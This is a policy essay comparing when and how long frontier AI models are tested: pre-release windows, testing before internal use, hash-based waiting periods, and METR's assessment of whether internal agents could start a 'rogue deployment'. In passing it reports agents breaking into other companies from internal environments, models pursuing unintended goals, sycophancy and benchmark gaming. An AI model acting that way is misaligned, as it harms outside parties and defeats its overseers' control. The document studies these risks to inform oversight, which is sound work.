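The most modest proposal keeps testing at the same stage but allows more time for it. Charnock and colleagues argue for weeks rather than days, using the European Code's 20 business days as their benchmark. They assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. Part of their argument is therefore for more labour, which a developer could also provide by paying for a larger team. The rest concerns work that has to happen in order, such as designing a test before debugging it. The AEF-1 standard, in the passage Chen quotes, justifies its own 20 days by "the various stages of evaluations".

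Developers can object that the model keeps changing and that delay is expensive, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The two are connected because testing before release has to end by launch day, so a company can lengthen it only by starting earlier, with a less finished model, or by launching later. Charnock and colleagues also grant that short testing windows suit developers because they fit release deadlines and tie up fewer staff.

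Starting tests on snapshots and checking the final version at the end would reduce the problem. Sharing snapshots wouldn't expose the model's inner workings, since Charnock and colleagues list them among the things a developer can share under black-box access, in which evaluators only send prompts and read the answers. Four weeks of access is also possible in practice. METR got access to GPT-5 from OpenAI 28 days (20 business days) before launch, though it is unclear whether the access lasted until launch day.

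Charnock and colleagues add that companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires, and infer that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak support for long testing windows, because most of the windows companies have volunteered were short.

### Testing before staff use the model

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues for testing much sooner. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model that is still inside the company can hurt people who have never used it. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it in secret, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended while staff rely on it for research. Testing just before public release is too late to prevent misuse by employees or misbehaviour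 by the model during internal work, and it does little to prevent theft.

A company can end a model's public release or stop using it internally, but thieves can still take the weights of a model that has been trained. METR therefore wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do, and to secure their systems, before they train it. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also asks for more disclosure about unreleased models and stronger protection for whistleblowers. METR still considers pre-release testing probably necessary, because it can prevent many harms by outside users, but not sufficient.

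Events in 2026 supported METR's concern. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Gioino reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say companies have often failed to put safeguards on their internal models.

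The best objection is that staff use is itself a test, and sometimes a better one than official testing. OpenAI discovered new kinds of failure in its model for long tasks only after employees started using it. The AI Futures Project, in *Beware delaying public deployment*, gives this objection some weight but would rather companies try a new model in settings with lower stakes than AI research. That seems fair, since a small group of employees could use a model for routine work, with few permissions, and still discover a lot about how it behaves.

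Early testing also makes it easier to act on a bad result. Anthropic's alignment researchers have described an approach in which developers look for signs of misalignment, roughly identify the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. Developers would allow internal and public use only when the model appeared well aligned, and would continue monitoring it afterwards.

### A wait that starts with a fingerprint

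METR didn't say how long the earlier tests should take. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, posting as annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait. A company could use a model snapshot only for safety testing until at least X calendar days after filing the snapshot's hash with an auditor.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. If the company changes the weights, the hash changes, so recomputing it later would show whether staff were using the version the company filed. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that nobody outside a company can now confirm that the system it tested is the one people are using, or that the test transcripts are complete. A hash would identify the version, but the company could still omit embarrassing transcripts.

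Under Wang's scheme, a legislative body would initially set the waiting period, X, at 10 days and might raise it to 90. The developer would take snapshots throughout training and file a hash for each. If it files a hash on 1 March with X at 10, the safety team can start testing that snapshot immediately, but programmers can't use it until 11 March. Training continues in the meantime, because further training of a snapshot's own weights doesn't count as using it. If the developer files a hash for a better snapshot on 6 March, staff can use that one from 16 March. Other employees would always work with a version at least ten days old, but the training run wouldn't slow down.

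Wang considered having the waiting period halt further training as well. She decided against it because developers would have a reason to take fewer snapshots for testing. Training methods would also improve during the wait, so the model's abilities could jump suddenly once training resumed.

The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any snapshot in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of ability would be exempt as harmless, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Wang expects that X will need to increase over time, because some problems, such as those that arise over long tasks or when many agents work together, take longer to appear in more capable models.

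If a harmful model is already causing damage and its developer has just trained a corrected version that could counter it, the auditor can make an emergency exception and release that one snapshot early. Staff may use it only to respond to that incident. A legislative or standards body then confirms or revokes the permission.

Wang's exception deals with part of a complaint about freezes in ordinary software. Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan of Netflix, in the abstract for QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), warn that when a company halts all releases after a failure, bugs stay unfixed and security patches wait. When the freeze ends, the backlog of changes goes out all at once. The exception would let an urgent repair through, but not an ordinary one. If testers found a modest fault on day nine and the developer retrained the model to remove it, the corrected snapshot would have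 a new hash and a new ten-day wait, so the developer might prefer to leave the fault alone.

One way round this, which Wang mentions, is to count testing time from any earlier snapshot that is sufficiently similar. Somebody would then have to judge similarity, which is hard when a little more training can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

Wang doesn't decide how large the penalty should be or how quickly an emergency permission must be reviewed. It is also unclear how anyone would determine that a model is "substantially more capable" than its predecessor without testing it first, so a hurried early test could put a model outside the rule. As she states it, the rule requires a wait but sets no standard that the model must meet. Because the rule allows safety testing during the wait, even a 90-day wait wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which they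 did while the company was testing them.

Other people value waiting periods mainly as a way to slow AI progress. This is the aim of Amodei's proposed law, which would keep new models out of capabilities research for 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Research would continue with the best model that had already finished its wait, which would be only slightly less advanced than the newest one. Lifland, whose group built the forecasting model, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

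Four months is disappointing for anyone who wants another year or two. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think that limiting the share of computing power spent on capabilities research would be about as good as a wait, or slightly better, and they would ideally do both. But even if a wait did little to slow AI development, it could still be very useful for testing. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 business days, roughly twice what the European Code suggests.

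### Assessing companies on a calendar

METR has also tried assessments that aren't tied to a particular model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

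Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to those models' raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR used this information, its own tests and public evidence to write a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report.

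METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment at that time, but couldn't have made one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

The design let METR examine the companies' unreleased models and the monitoring around them, and no launch depended on when METR finished. The companies also had no right to approve the public report as a whole, unlike in some of METR's earlier evaluations. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the breadth of the work and the depth of access let METR put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed. For risks from misalignment, METR considers periodic assessments of companies much more promising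 than assessments of a single model at its public release.

METR made substantial concessions to get this access. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. Participants could remove or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It didn't contest every redaction, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR disclosed all of this itself, stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards next time.

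Testing on a fixed schedule also leaves gaps. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, between the first assessment and the planned second one. METR had warned that the risk would grow, but a general warning doesn't stop a particular test from going wrong. Testing more often would help, though Anthropic found in 2024 that testing every three months encouraged its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

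Another weakness of periodic reports is that they don't coincide with a decision. A company that gets a bad result before a launch must at least decide whether to go ahead, but it can read a bad periodic report and change nothing. Tying reports to decisions would fix this, for example by barring a company from giving its agents more access until it had responded to the latest report. METR has used both periodic reporting and pre-release testing, and evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the same few months.

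### The gap between internal and public models

Like METR, the AI Futures Project notes that companies use models internally first, but it draws a different lesson about public release. It worries most about a model that does AI research and helps build its own successor. If that model has the wrong goals, or serves only a few people at the company, the successor may too. The company might delay the successor's public release to test it carefully, but by then it could depend on the successor's work and face strong pressure to launch. On this view, the company made the important decision earlier, when it let staff use the first model for research.

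Delaying public release has drawbacks if internal work continues. Outside researchers can't study the best models or use them for safety work, the public and most officials know less about what AI can do, and the few people with access become relatively more powerful. Once staff are using a model, every extra week of testing before public release adds a week to the gap between internal and public access.

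Outsiders can only estimate how far AI companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart of Anthropic's models to calculate that the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. He thinks companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. The AI Futures Project favours a similar restriction for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research.

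The AI Futures Project concedes most on misuse, the hardest problem for this argument. It accepts that delaying the release of the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years, because public release teaches people about the risks and lets more defenders use the models. It thinks delay would probably do harm in the longer term.

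The answer may also depend on the kind of misuse. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a developer can make a model refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much. In hacking, defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. The AI Futures Project also considers the opposite policy of keeping public models well behind internal ones so that defenders always have better tools. It worries that this would be expensive and hard to sustain, and that a sudden jump in public models would leave society unprepared.

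Overall, it expects public release to look good by most people's values unless they focus narrowly on human misuse over the next few weeks or months. But much of pre-deployment evaluation is meant to detect that kind of misuse. A company testing whether a new model can help with a cyberattack wants to know what strangers could do with it next month. The judgement that Mythos should have come out soon after training also uses global catastrophe as its threshold for risk, and a model can cause plenty of damage by hacking without reaching that threshold.

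A staged release is an obvious compromise. *Proposal*, an online post, recommends adapting Anthropic's Project Glasswing into a standard, partly because giving selected partners access to Mythos made its hacking ability widely known in advance. The AI Futures Project doubts that this is enough, because a limited release misses most of the benefits of a full one. Both could be right, since people learned about one ability through Glasswing but couldn't find out for themselves what else the model could do.

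The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that competitors can use a public model in their own AI research or train new models on its answers, which would speed up AI development across the field. It guesses that the benefits still outweigh this drawback, but holds the whole view tentatively. It also acknowledges that delaying public release might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

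The AI Futures Project suspects that the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws discussed earlier could do net harm by adding steps before public release. This criticism applies less to California's law than to the others, because it also requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

### What a launch date is good for

A fixed date forces people to finish. Elicitation has no natural end, so without a deadline evaluators could always justify another round, and managers could put off responding until the results were complete. The rush of drug approvals before the FDA's deadlines showed that a date can concentrate effort, but time pressure also tends to favour whatever happens by default. A deadline would be safer for AI if an unfinished evaluation postponed the release by default.

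Companies also learn things from release that they can't learn from tests. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users passed its checks in April 2025, and the problem became obvious within days of release. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that some dangerous abilities may appear only once a system is operating in complicated real-world conditions. But CFG concludes that governments should intervene earlier, before development, not that companies should release models sooner. Learning from release is reasonable when the likely harm is small and the company can withdraw the model, but not when the model might help someone make a biological weapon.

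The strongest argument against simply adding days of testing is that evaluators may have no better tests to run. Cotra writes that researchers haven't settled on a way to test whether AI systems might work against human control as they become more powerful. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks, and running them for another month would not help.

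This objection is much weaker for dangerous abilities, where extra elicitation has worked before, as with o1-preview. For questions about control, a delay would need to come with a better plan for using the time. Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. An evaluator could then point to a specific claim it hadn't had time to check, which is a more persuasive reason for delay than a general wish for more testing.

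### Disagreements about facts and about danger

Some of these disputes are about facts, and better records could settle them. Evaluators could log when they found each problem, which would show how many more they find in four weeks than in one. Companies could publish how many serious faults they found through staff use and how many through formal tests. They could also report when employees first used each model, so outsiders could measure the gap directly. The effect of a waiting period on AI progress is also a factual question, though for now the only answers come from forecasts.

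Other disputes would remain even with perfect records, because people fear different things. Someone who mainly worries about criminals using the next model will want long tests before public release and may not mind a long gap between internal use and that release. Someone who worries about AI systems doing AI research will care much more about when staff get access. Anyone who fears that a few companies will become too powerful has a reason to want public release soon after internal use, even at some risk of misuse.

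The proposals are more compatible than they appear. A company could let outside evaluators test a model for several weeks before anyone used it for research, then release it to staff and the public at about the same time. This would provide the weeks of testing that Charnock and colleagues want and the earlier tests that METR wants, without widening the gap between internal and public release that worries the AI Futures Project. It wouldn't work for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic thought safe enough for its own employees but too dangerous for the public. The developer of such a model has to accept the gap, release the model publicly despite the risk of misuse, or withhold it from its own staff too.
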